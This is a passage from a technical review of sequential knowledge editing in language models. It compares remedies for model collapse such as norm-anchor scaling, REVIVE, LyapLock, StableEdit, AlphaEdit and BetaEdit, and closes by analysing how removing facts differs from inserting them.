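The weights grow whenever the target is longer than the layer's current output for that key. Liu and colleagues found that both lengths increased with the norm of the weights during editing, and that the target's length increased more steeply. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by roughly the same factor above 1, so the norm grows exponentially. In MEMIT runs on Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did rise almost linearly.

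However, the norm does not grow exponentially in every long sequence. In the 10,000-edit GPT-J run, it grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits and less than fourfold over the next 8,000.

Their remedy, norm-anchor scaling, keeps the direction of each target vector but rescales it to a fixed length, taken from trial edits on the unedited model. If the weights still grow, the layer's current outputs become longer than the rescaled targets, and the next edits shrink the weights.

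After 20,877 single CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, the method's efficacy was 98%, compared with 66% for AlphaEdit and 51% for MEMIT. Most GLUE scores stayed stable, but paraphrase detection declined noticeably. The method helped less on Qwen2.5-7B, where its efficacy was 90% against AlphaEdit's 85% and its paraphrase score was slightly lower (55% against 58%).

To test whether the rescaling merely weakens every edit, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 single edits to fresh models. Efficacy did not fall overall, but among the quarter of facts whose targets shrank most, MEMIT lost 0.8 points of efficacy and 2.8 points on paraphrases.

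The same preprint also contains evidence that norm growth is only part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues added the rescaling to MEMIT on Llama3-8B, the point of collapse moved from 400 edits to 1,500, which is still very early. With AlphaEdit it moved from 4,000 to beyond the end of the stream, and none of the other three editors they combined with rescaling lasted that long. AlphaEdit's restriction on input directions must therefore contribute something that rescaling does not. They left ENCORE out of their main comparison and reported it in an appendix because they had no official settings for the models they used.

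### Damage to the strongest directions

Norms measure how much the weights change and ignore which parts of the matrix change. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* concentrates on the second question, using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0$$

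Each part takes the component of the key along an input direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and adds the result to the output along u_i. The dominant parts are those with the largest singular values.

When LLaMA3-8B's feed-forward matrices were rebuilt from only their largest singular components, which made up the top 5% of the sum of all singular values, the model recovered about 63% of its performance on GLUE tasks. Another experiment added random noise of equal norm to different groups of input directions. Noise in the dominant groups sharply lowered GLUE scores, while noise in the weakest groups had little or no effect. This comparison may exaggerate the difference because each group held an equal share of the total singular value, so the dominant groups contained fewer directions and the same amount of noise was more concentrated in them.

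The third experiment tracked the dominant parts of the matrix during the 20-round MEMIT run, in which scores fell rapidly after the tenth round. Individual dominant directions gradually turned until they were nearly orthogonal to their original positions by round 20. A broader measure, the similarity between the dominant part of the matrix before and after editing, dropped sharply only after about round 15, later than the scores. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that this drop and the collapse go together than which one causes the other.

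Their remedy, REVIVE, works as a filter on the output of any locate-then-edit method. It expresses the proposed weight change in terms of the original singular directions:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}$$

It then sets a_ij to zero whenever u_i or v_j belongs to the dominant group and applies the rest of the update. A threshold sets the share of the total singular value that the dominant group must cover, and results changed little over a wide range of thresholds.

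With 10,000 facts edited in batches of 100, the filter raised MEMIT's efficacy on LLaMA3 from 62% to 96% on CounterFact and from 0.1% to 83% on zsRE. GLUE scores fell almost to zero within 3,000 edits under plain MEMIT and after 8,000 under AlphaEdit, while filtered methods kept an average of 86% of the original performance. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* extended the sequence to 20,000 edits, and the filtered methods still scored far better than the unfiltered ones.

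REVIVE also kept the norms down. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the norm reached 20,947 with plain MEMIT but only 163 with the filter. The filter may therefore work because it protects the right directions or because it keeps the weights from growing.

### Interference between edits

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, examined what later edits do to earlier ones. Say that edit e moved the Space Needle to Paris, with key k_e. By the end of the sequence, the layer's output for k_e has moved by the sum of α_i(β_i·k_e) over all edits i. The term for i = e is the intended move, and every other term is unwanted. Cao and colleagues measure the unwanted part as

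$$N_e=\sum_{(i,j)\neq(e,e)}(\beta_i\cdot k_e)\,(\beta_j\cdot k_e)\,(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)$$

The factors with k_e and β are large when one fact's key activates another fact's edit. The factor with the two α vectors is large when edits push the output in similar directions. Suppose each of 999 other edits moves the Space Needle's output by 1% of the intended distance. These shifts add up to about ten times that distance if they all point the same way, and about a third of it if they are orthogonal.

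AlphaEdit addresses the activations, but its editing performance still degrades over long sequences. Cao and colleagues concluded that the overlap between output directions also needs attention. Their method, DeltaEdit, reduces this overlap with changing orthogonality constraints, and they report a 16.8% improvement in editing performance over the strongest competing method. The noise formula concerns edited facts. It would also describe damage to an unedited fact if that fact's key replaced k_e, but the reported gain is in editing performance.

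Damage also accumulates because MEMIT assumes that WK₀ = V₀, which holds only for the first edit. By the 500th edit, the matrix returns slightly wrong values for many stored keys, and the formula preserves those values as if they were correct. The errors can build up because nothing in the formula pulls the layer back to its original outputs.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, measure the error against the original values V₀ instead. They call it the preservation loss, P_t = ‖W_tK₀ − V₀‖², and require its long-run average to stay within a budget D, which they set as a multiple of the loss after a single edit. A running quantity Z records how far past edits have overshot the budget:

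$$Z_{t+1}=\max\!\Big(Z_t+\frac{P_t-D}{\sqrt D},\ \sqrt D\Big)$$

The preservation term in the next edit has the weight Z/√D, which starts at 1, so preservation and editing count equally. If the first edit leaves a loss of 2D, the weight rises to 2. Once the loss is under budget, the weight falls again, but never below 1. The formula for each edit also moves the outputs back towards V₀ and protects the facts written earlier in the sequence. Wang and colleagues use Lyapunov optimisation, a technique from control theory, to prove that the average loss stays within the budget as long as Z grows more slowly than the number of edits.

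In their tests with 10,000 facts in batches of 100, the preservation loss stayed near its threshold under LyapLock and kept rising under the other methods. On LLaMA3, LyapLock's CounterFact efficacy was 95%, compared with 73% for AlphaEdit. The other methods' GLUE scores were almost zero by the end, while LyapLock's model kept its general performance after 20,000 edits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of general performance mostly cover language understanding and include too little on abilities such as coding and mathematical reasoning.

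### Subtracting what the edits have in common

Two recent editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, can handle much longer sequences of edits than MEMIT. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this stability to a step both editors share, which the paper calls lifelong normalisation.

UltraEdit and RLEdit both start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which shows how the output should move to make the new answer more probable. Lifelong normalisation subtracts the average of all the gradients so far from this one and divides the result by their standard deviation, updating both statistics with every batch. UltraEdit then finds the weight change that best produces the normalised shifts, with a penalty on the size of the change. RLEdit first passes the normalised vectors through a small auxiliary network.

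Judging by the drift arithmetic, this helps because it removes the part of each gradient that all edits share, leaving the part specific to one fact. The shared part pushes the weights in a similar direction every time, so its effect grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits. The remaining parts of unrelated edits are close to orthogonal. Ma and colleagues prove that updates become orthogonal on average and stay bounded in size if the gradient distribution changes more and more slowly. They cannot check this condition directly, but the running estimates settled in their experiments. On GPT-J, the cosine between consecutive updates stayed close to zero with normalisation and moved far from it without.

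If this explanation is right, early edits should also help later ones, because they improve the estimate of the shared part. Ma and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20,000 edits in 200 steps. Facts from the second half of the edits scored better after the full sequence than in a model that had received only the second half. They call this the positive cumulative effect, and it contradicts the natural expectation that every edit reduces the model's capacity for further ones.

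Their editor, StableEdit, uses this effect by making a few warm-up edits before the real ones. It also replaces the division by standard deviations with full whitening, which removes correlations between the dimensions of the gradient as well. On Mistral-7B, leaving out the warm-up lowered efficacy from 78.9% to 77.0%, and leaving out whitening lowered it to 75.1%. The warm-up facts need not resemble the later ones, since scores changed by an average of 0.43 points when Ma and colleagues used medical facts instead.

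Without lifelong normalisation, efficacy dropped to 39.1%, the same to one decimal place as the unedited model's, and the other scores also matched. The updates became so small that the edits did not take effect, although the abstract of *More Edits, More Stable* describes the result as an immediate performance collapse. The test shows that the editor needs normalisation to write facts at all, but not that normalisation prevents a model from breaking down.

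The long runs are better evidence. After 500,000 edits in batches of 100, StableEdit's efficacy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 72%, compared with 69% for UltraEdit and 25% before editing. Some sequences reached two million edits. GLUE scores stayed close to the unedited model's up to 30,000 edits, the longest sequence for which Ma and colleagues report them.

Liu and colleagues got weaker results from the same kind of editor when they wrote CounterFact facts one at a time. On Llama3-8B, efficacy was 60% for UltraEdit and 65% for RLEdit. The datasets and the model version differed, but the number of facts per step may also matter, because an editor that writes 100 facts at once can balance them against one another.

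### Where the explanations agree and compete

Drift depends on how large the changes are and how closely their directions align. ENCORE and norm-anchor scaling act on size, while DeltaEdit and lifelong normalisation act on alignment, so these explanations can all be true. The plug-in tests of norm-anchor scaling support this, since the model lasted much longer with two kinds of control than with either alone.

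The explanations differ on what makes drift harmful. Gupta and colleagues attribute the harm to edited layers that outweigh the rest of the model. REVIVE attributes it to changes in a small set of dominant directions, where even a modest change could do serious damage. The noise experiment supports the REVIVE account, but it used random noise rather than real edits. Deciding between the two explanations would take long runs of real edits with equal drift, some inside the dominant directions and some outside.

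Researchers also disagree over whether limiting each step is enough. ENCORE's penalty only limits the size of each step, and the model kept its general abilities through 10,000 edits. Liu and colleagues, however, predict that such limits can leave the loop between weights and targets in place. The two groups used different batch sizes, so both could be right about their own setting.

The table shows CounterFact scores for LLaMA3-8B. Each group ran its own tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

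| Method | Edits | Facts per step | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0 | – | 7.0% | 9.4% | 89.7% |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | 100 | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 100 | 95.6% | 84.6% | 62.2% |
| LyapLock | 10,000 | 100 | 94.6% | 81.7% | 69.0% |
| Norm-anchor scaling | 20,877 | 1 | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

Every remedy left the neighbourhood score 20 to 30 points below the unedited model's. Preventing collapse therefore does not prevent damage to facts close to the edited ones, such as the locations of other landmarks in Seattle.

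None of these groups tested its remedy on removal; in all of their experiments, the editor gave the model a new answer. The drift arithmetic applies to any sequence of weight changes, including removals, but the remedies also depend on what the editor writes. If every removal steers the model towards the same refusal, the output directions α may overlap far more than they do for varied new answers, and drift would then grow faster than the square root of the number of requests. Lifelong normalisation could even work against removal, because it subtracts whatever the edits have in common, which may be the refusal itself.

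## Updates confined to a null space

Size penalties, rescaled targets and normalised gradients all let an editor change the layer's output for any input. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts these changes. It attributes the damage from sequential editing to the trade-off in MEMIT's objective between preserving old knowledge and adding new facts. It argues that editors give the new facts too much weight, overfit them, and lose a little more old knowledge with each update. Its method replaces the trade-off with a requirement that every update preserve old knowledge.

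### From the condition to the formula

A weight change Δ moves the layer's output for a key k by Δk. If ΔK₀ = 0, the outputs for all protected keys stay exactly where they were:

$$(W+\Delta)K_0=WK_0=V_0$$

The null space of K₀ (strictly, its left null space) is the set of vectors x for which x⊤K₀ = 0, that is, the vectors orthogonal to every protected key. The condition ΔK₀ = 0 means that every row of Δ lies in this space.

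Fang and colleagues estimate K₀K₀⊤ from Wikipedia, as MEMIT does. They can use this product in place of K₀ because the two have the same null space. If x⊤K₀K₀⊤ = 0, then x⊤K₀K₀⊤x = ‖K₀⊤x‖² = 0, so K₀⊤x = 0.

They then compute perpendicular eigenvectors of K₀K₀⊤. Each eigenvalue measures how large the protected keys' components are along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero form the columns of a matrix Û, and the projector is P = ÛÛ⊤. Multiplying a key by P keeps only its component along these eigenvectors. The protected keys have no such component, so PK₀ = 0.

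Replacing Δ by ΔP in MEMIT's objective makes the preservation term constant, and it drops out. Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the change and, for sequential editing, a term for the keys K_p of all earlier edits:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\;\big\|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1-V_1\big\|^2+\big\|\tilde\Delta P\big\|^2+\big\|\tilde\Delta PK_p\big\|^2$$

The last term assumes that the layer already returns the right values for the earlier edits, so any further movement counts as an error. Setting the derivative to zero, and using P⊤ = P and P² = P, gives

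$$\Delta=R_1K_1^{\top}P\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\big)^{-1}$$

Here Δ already includes the projection, and R₁ is the same residual as in MEMIT's formula. The projector depends only on K₀, so an editor computes it once and reuses it for every request.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three inputs, one output and weights W = (1, 2, 0). The protected key is (1, 0, 0), for which the layer returns 1. The key being edited is (0.6, 0.8, 0), for which the layer returns 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and the edit should change this output to 0.

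The smallest weight change that brings the edited key's output to 0 is a multiple of that key. The key has length 1, so the change is −2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.32, −1.76, 0). The new weights (−0.32, 0.24, 0) give 0 for the edited key, but they also lower the protected output from 1 to −0.32.

The protected key uses only the first coordinate. The projector sets that coordinate to zero, which turns the edited key into (0, 0.8, 0), and the change in the weights must be a multiple of this vector. To lower the edited key's output by 2.2, the change's second entry has to be −2.2/0.8 = −2.75, so the change is (0, −2.75, 0) and the new weights are (1, −0.75, 0). The output is now 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the edited key and still 1 for the protected one.

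The price is a larger change, with a length of 2.75 instead of 2.2. For any key k whose output must move by r, the smallest exact change within the null space is

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{\|Pk\|^2},\qquad \|\Delta\|=\frac{\|r\|}{\|Pk\|}$$

The size of the required change is inversely proportional to the length of the key's unprotected part. With a residual of 2.2, an unprotected part of 0.1 would require a change of 22, and one of 0.01 a change of 220. If the key had no unprotected part, no exact edit would exist.

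AlphaEdit's size penalty prevents such extremes by moving the output only part of the way to its target. For a single fact with no earlier edits, the fraction is ‖Pk‖²/(1 + ‖Pk‖²). In the example, this is 39%, and the edited output is 1.34.

Projection protects the knowledge in the sample but can disturb other knowledge more than the plain update does, so the choice of sample matters a great deal. For example, the key (0, 1, 0), which is not in the sample, originally gives 2. It gives 0.24 after the plain update and −0.75 after the projected one.

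### How long the protection lasts

Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts into each model in batches of 100. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on paraphrases and 67.9% on neighbourhood prompts, compared with 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, where MEMIT reached 98.6% on efficacy, AlphaEdit mainly improved the neighbourhood score, from 63.6% to 75.5%. With AlphaEdit, LLaMA3 also kept its original scores on six general tasks, including MMLU, through 3,000 edits, while the competing editors brought those scores close to zero by about 2,000.

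In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the released code and came within about two points of the published efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. They could not reproduce the published text quality. On LLaMA3, the score for how closely the generated text resembles a reference article was 3.4, compared with the published 32.4. They found a probable fault in the code that generates text, but the edited models still wrote incoherently after they replaced that code. It is unclear whether a second fault or the editing itself was responsible.

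How well the method works also depends on the model's design. Efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, but it rose only from 46% to 49% on Phi-3 and reached just 45% on Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2 fails because it rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state, so a change to the weights no longer changes the hidden state proportionally.

The protection weakened beyond the original range. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48% to 49% on all four models they tested, about what random choice would give. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98% and LLaMA3-8B at 69%, a recovery that Suresh and Hariharan could not explain. The LLaMA3 figure is close to the 67% reported in *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and the 73% reported in the ENCORE paper, also at 10,000 edits. LLaMA3's general abilities did not recover. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about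 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. After roughly 5,000 edits it also did much worse on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and still answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

### Knowledge leakage

If every update leaves the protected outputs exactly unchanged, a model should keep its general abilities. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only for an exact null space, and in practice the projector is approximate for two reasons.

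AlphaEdit's results can depend on the sample used to estimate K₀. *Moir* (2026) compares AlphaEdit using keys estimated from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with AlphaEdit using the paper's own alternative set of keys. The choice made little difference on OLMo2 and Llama3. On Qwen3, the combined score for preserved abilities was about 0.20 with the WikiText keys and 0.60 with the alternative keys, and scores on school mathematics and programming were almost zero with the WikiText keys.

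The other, more basic reason, which Liu and colleagues point out in *BetaEdit*, is that K₀K₀⊤ typically has full rank, so the protected keys use every direction at least slightly. No eigenvalue is zero, so the true null space contains only the zero vector, and projecting onto it would block every edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a cut-off as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.01, and Liu and colleagues give it as 0.02.

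Liu and colleagues call the resulting disturbance knowledge leakage. Their measure is the square root of LyapLock's preservation loss:

$$KL=\big\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\big\|_F$$

where Δ is the sum of all updates so far. Because WK₀ = V₀ for the original weights, the square of this quantity is the sum, over all eigenvectors u of K₀K₀⊤, of the eigenvalue times ‖Δu‖². A direction below the cut-off has a small eigenvalue, but it adds a lot of leakage if the weights change enough along it.

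Suppose the example has a second protected key, (0, 0.1, 0), for which the layer originally returns 0.2. The second direction now has an eigenvalue of 0.01, which is below the 0.02 cut-off, so the projector still allows updates along it. The update (0, −2.75, 0) moves this output from 0.2 to −0.075. The change is larger than the original output, and later edits along the same direction can add to it.

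Over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projector. The difference in their penalties may explain this. MEMIT penalises change along a direction by λ times that direction's eigenvalue, so the penalty is 300 at an eigenvalue of 0.02 and a λ of 15,000. AlphaEdit drops this preservation term and keeps only the general size penalty, which Liu and colleagues set to 10, following AlphaEdit's own settings. AlphaEdit therefore restrains weight changes less than MEMIT does for eigenvalues between about 0.0007 and 0.02.

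Lowering the cut-off reduces leakage but leaves a smaller unprotected part of each key, so exact edits need larger changes. Raising it makes editing easier but exposes more of the old knowledge.

### Protecting earlier edits

The term with K_p in AlphaEdit's formula makes it a history-aware update, one whose formula also protects the keys of all earlier edits. MEMIT can use the same device. For one fact at a time its update becomes

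$$\Delta_t=r_tk_t^{\top}\Big(k_tk_t^{\top}+\sum_{s<t}k_sk_s^{\top}+\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

An editor needs only the running sum of the products k_sk_s⊤, so it does not have to store a growing list of keys.

This term should help the model remember earlier edits. The surprise is how much it helps everything else. In one comparison on LLaMA3, 2,000 single edits without it left efficacy at zero and the MMLU score at 10%. With it, efficacy was 95.6% and the MMLU score 59.8%. (This MMLU score is a macro-averaged F1, the average over the four answer letters of a measure that combines precision and recall. A model that always picks the same letter gets about 10%.)

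Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem. Let A be the ordinary sequence of updates and B the history-aware one. Then for any number of edits T above 1,

$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{(B)}\Big\|_F<\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^{(A)}\Big\|_F$$

History-aware updates cause less weight drift because the history term steers each new update away from the keys of earlier edits, which lowers the cross terms in the drift formula.

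A second edit to the example shows the mechanism, again with exact fits for simplicity. After the projected edit the weights are (1, −0.75, 0), and the only protected key is the original (1, 0, 0). Suppose the next key is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and its output must fall by 1. An editor that ignores earlier edits makes the update (0, −0.6, −0.8), which spoils the first edit by moving its output from 0 to −0.48. A history-aware editor also protects the first edit's key, (0.6, 0.8, 0), so only the third coordinate is free and the update is (0, 0, −1.25). This update is longer than the ordinary one, 1.25 against 1. But the two edits together add up to (0, −2.75, −1.25), which has a length of 3.02, compared with 3.44 without history, entirely because the updates overlap less.

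The theorem assumes that updates do not conflict, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero or positive. In the example, if the second output must rise by 1 instead of falling, the ordinary update (0, 0.6, 0.8) partly undoes the first edit. The ordinary editor's total drift is then only 2.29, while the history-aware editor still ends at 3.02. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases because edits that cancel would move the model back towards its original state, whereas leakage in their runs grew steadily. They consider the assumption reasonable for CounterFact and zsRE, where each edit has its own subject.

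Three other ways of restraining the updates more strongly reduced the drift somewhat but made editing notably worse: doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000, replacing the historical keys with keys from randomly chosen facts, and using RECT, a method that sets the small entries of each update to zero. So the benefit depends on protecting the keys that the editor has used.

A later analysis by Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derives upper bounds on the weights that grow in proportion to the number of edits for ordinary updates and with its logarithm for history-aware ones. The logarithm arises because the matrix in the formula gains a term with every edit, so the update at step t shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like the logarithm of t. The paper also derives a sequential update that gives the same weights as one batch solve over all the facts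 so far, apart from rounding errors, and the bound for this update does not grow. These are worst-case bounds, and they assume that the residuals stay below a fixed size. The preprint on norm anchors found that target vectors lengthen as the weights grow, which could break that assumption.

### Putting the penalty back

BetaEdit, the method that Liu and colleagues built on this analysis, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the preservation term that AlphaEdit had dropped, so that leakage inside the approximate null space carries a cost again. And it recomputes the projector as edits accumulate, so that the projector covers earlier edits as well as the original knowledge. The update at step t is

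$$\Delta_t=R_tK_t^{\top}P_t\Big(\lambda_2I+\big(K_tK_t^{\top}+C^{(t)}\big)P_t\Big)^{-1},\qquad C^{(t)}=\lambda_1K_0K_0^{\top}+\sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^{\top}$$

Here λ₂ is the general size penalty, λ₁ sets the penalty on leakage, and P_t projects onto the directions in which C⁽ᵗ⁾ has eigenvalues below the cut-off. Recomputing P_t takes a lot of computation, so BetaEdit does so once every 1,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with one fact per step, which is harder than AlphaEdit's batches of 100. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact by their stricter top-prediction measure. All three methods used history-aware updates.

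| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97.0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | BetaEdit | 98.0% | 90.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
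| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

When both methods used a record of earlier edits, MEMIT lasted longer than AlphaEdit on two of the three models. AlphaEdit's lead over plain MEMIT in other tests may therefore come more from this record than from its projector.

LLaMA3 also stayed usable after editing with BetaEdit. Its MMLU score was 59.0% after 5,000 edits and 57.4% after 10,000, by which point the models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit had collapsed. Editing still damaged neighbouring facts, lowering the strict specificity score from 21.8% to 10.2%.

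On LLaMA3 and Qwen3, BetaEdit needed both the leakage penalty and the refreshed projector. With either one removed, efficacy on CounterFact was zero after 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered efficacy by only a few points, even after 10,000 edits. On LLaMA3, setting the strength of the leakage penalty, λ₁, to 10 or less led to collapse, while setting it to 10,000 restricted changes to the weights so much that edits failed.

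When Liu and colleagues added the refreshed projector to MEMIT and two related editors, all three remained effective through 10,000 edits. EvoEdit is similar but updates the projector after every step. It takes the part of the newly edited keys that still lies in the free directions and removes from the projector the directions that part spans. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100, Lyu and colleagues measured an efficacy of 98% for EvoEdit and 67% for AlphaEdit. After 2,000 single edits, accuracy on the first 100 had dropped by 53% under AlphaEdit and by 2% under EvoEdit.

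Protecting every past edit in this way shrinks the null space, because each key with a new component removes a direction from it. A layer has only as many directions as a key has entries, so eventually new edits must either be rejected or allowed to disturb some old ones. A softer constraint delays this point. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) softens the constraint further than BetaEdit does. Its editor has no strict condition, only penalties for departing from the original weights and from a set of anchor pairs, and it includes strict methods as limiting cases.

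History-aware editing also depends on each edit having its own key, taken at the last token of the subject's name. When Liu and colleagues took the key at the last token of the prompt instead, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on LLaMA3 was 54.7% after 300 edits even with the history term, and the model had collapsed by 2,000. They expect similar trouble when several edits share one subject. This matters for removal because a request to forget a person involves several edits to one subject, and TOFU has 20 questions about each invented author. If an editor anchors all 20 at the author's name, their keys will be nearly identical, and protecting the first removal will hinder the second whenever the two require different outputs. Using a single refusal target would ease this conflict because the outputs would be much the same. Both points are inferred by analogy from runs that inserted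 facts, although researchers have also tried AlphaEdit as a removal method.

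## How removing a fact differs from inserting one

Nearly all the experiments on collapse inserted new answers into models. Anyone who applies their results to unlearning reasons roughly that because repeated editing collapses models, repeated removal will too, and the same remedies will help. This reasoning rests on five premises.

1. Removal changes the same weights as insertion, in the same way.
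2. Removal aims at a definite target, as insertion does.
3. Successive requests are unrelated.
4. Success is as easy to see for a removal as for an insertion.
5. An editor may keep a record of earlier requests.

All five hold, at least roughly, in the usual insertion experiments, but for removal each holds only in part, and how far depends on the method.

### The weights that change

Locate-then-edit methods remove a fact with the same computation they use to insert one. AlphaEdit, for example, computes the same key for the Space Needle and solves the same equation whether the new answer is "Paris" or "I don't know". Only the target value v differs, so weight drift, knowledge leakage and interference between edits arise in the same way in both cases.

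*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024), an editor built for removal, removes strings such as email addresses without writing a new answer. It finds columns of the second feed-forward matrix that respond strongly to the prompt and push the model towards a token of the string. It converts each column into scores over the vocabulary, lowers the score of the unwanted token, and converts the result back into a column. The method has no target value and no table of protected keys, so a null-space constraint would have to take some other form.

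Gradient methods differ more, because gradient ascent and NPO can train every layer, including attention. A remedy that controls the norm of a few feed-forward matrices therefore covers only part of the change. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIT to Forget* that removal has to change a broader set of weights, because editors confined to a small, fixed set, such as AlphaEdit, can leave the knowledge intact elsewhere in the network. Their method for streams of removal requests updates the attention and feed-forward parts of the quarter of layers that matter most for each request.

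The mathematics of the two approaches is closer than this suggests. For any matrix W that multiplies a vector k, the gradient of a loss L is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_WL=\sum_{\text{tokens}}g\,k^{\top}$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. Each term has the same rank-one form as an edit to a single fact, but a training step uses the keys of all tokens instead of one key per subject, changes many matrices, and is repeated many times per request. The drift arithmetic therefore applies to gradient methods too, but the limits tuned for one closed-form edit may not.

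### The target

Removing a fact only requires that the model stop giving the old answer, and almost any other output, including gibberish, meets that condition. A refusal target specifies what the model should output instead. The residual is then well defined, and it shrinks to zero once the layer returns the target value.

Gradient ascent has no such stopping point. When Li and colleagues used it to remove 40 real-world facts from Llama2-7B, the model's answers contained none of the words of the correct answers, either for those facts or for the ones it should have kept (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.00 on both). But a definite target does not prevent damage on its own. ROME, which used refusals as targets, scored 0.04 on the facts to be kept, while AlphaEdit scored 0.69.

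Refusing to answer also differs from unlearning as it is defined, which is behaving like a model that never saw the fact. A model that had never seen the Space Needle's location might decline to answer, or it might guess Portland. Xu and colleagues score forgetting by comparing the unlearned model's results on the forget set with those of a model trained without it. The score is 1 only if the two match, and it falls whether the unlearned model retains too much or too little. This gives unlearning a definite endpoint in principle, but finding it requires a retrained model, and the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining. Li and colleagues defend refusal as a substitute because developers already train chat models to admit ignorance. This defence is weaker for base models, which have had no such training.

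### Requests that resemble each other

Most edits in CounterFact have different subjects, and their new answers vary, although many edits share the same answer. Removal requests are likely to cluster around the same subject and answer. One person may ask a company to delete an address, an employer and a telephone number, and the same refusal would work for all three.

The subject's key is nearly the same in all such requests. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) put the same names into different sentence templates and compared the vectors at the first layer that MEMIT edits in Llama3-8B-Instruct. Each name's vectors were highly similar across templates.

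What follows from this is a derivation, and no experiment here has measured it. Take the smallest weight change that moves the output for key k by exactly the residual r, ignoring all other keys. The overlap of two such changes, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is

$$\Delta_s=\frac{r_sk_s^{\top}}{\|k_s\|^2},\qquad \cos(\Delta_s,\Delta_t)=\cos(r_s,r_t)\,\cos(k_s,k_t)$$

This is the earlier formula for the inner product of two single-fact edits, divided by their norms. The same result holds for ROME's published formula, with C⁻¹k in place of k.

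The residual is the target value minus the layer's current output. Suppose that all targets and outputs have the same length and that any two different ones are orthogonal. Two insertions with different subjects and different answers then have orthogonal residuals. Two removals with different subjects but the same refusal share a target, which accounts for half of each residual's squared length, so their residuals have a cosine of 0.5. The table assumes a key overlap of 0.1 between different subjects and 1 between requests about the same subject.

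| Two requests | Residual overlap | Key overlap | Overlap of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different subjects, different answers | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Different subjects, one refusal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| One subject, different answers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One subject, one refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Drift grows faster when changes overlap, so removals can add up faster than unrelated insertions. However, the table compares changes computed from the same weights, whereas each edit in a sequence starts from the weights left by the previous one. If two requests share both the key and the refusal, the first removal already makes the layer return the refusal value, so the second residual is close to zero and adds almost no drift. Removing the answers to twenty questions about one invented author with a locate-then-edit method might then cause little more drift than removing one.

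A stream of requests about many different people is more worrying. With a key overlap of 0.1, each removal moves the output for every other subject a tenth of the remaining distance towards the refusal. After t removals, the output for a subject that nobody asked to remove has moved 1 − 0.9ᵗ of the way, which is 65% after ten removals and more than 99% after fifty. The drift then levels off only because the layer returns the refusal value for everybody. A history-aware update with exact fits reduces these figures to 53% and 85% but does not stop the drift, because it protects only earlier edits.

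Real editors should do better than this toy model, since the factor C⁻¹ weakens the directions that most keys share. With an effective overlap of 0.01, the ordinary update reaches 63% only after a hundred removals. The prediction is easy to test by counting, as requests accumulate, how often a model refuses questions about people it should still know. Li and colleagues had the model write a tailored refusal for each question to make its answers more trustworthy. Such refusals might also help here because they make the targets less alike.

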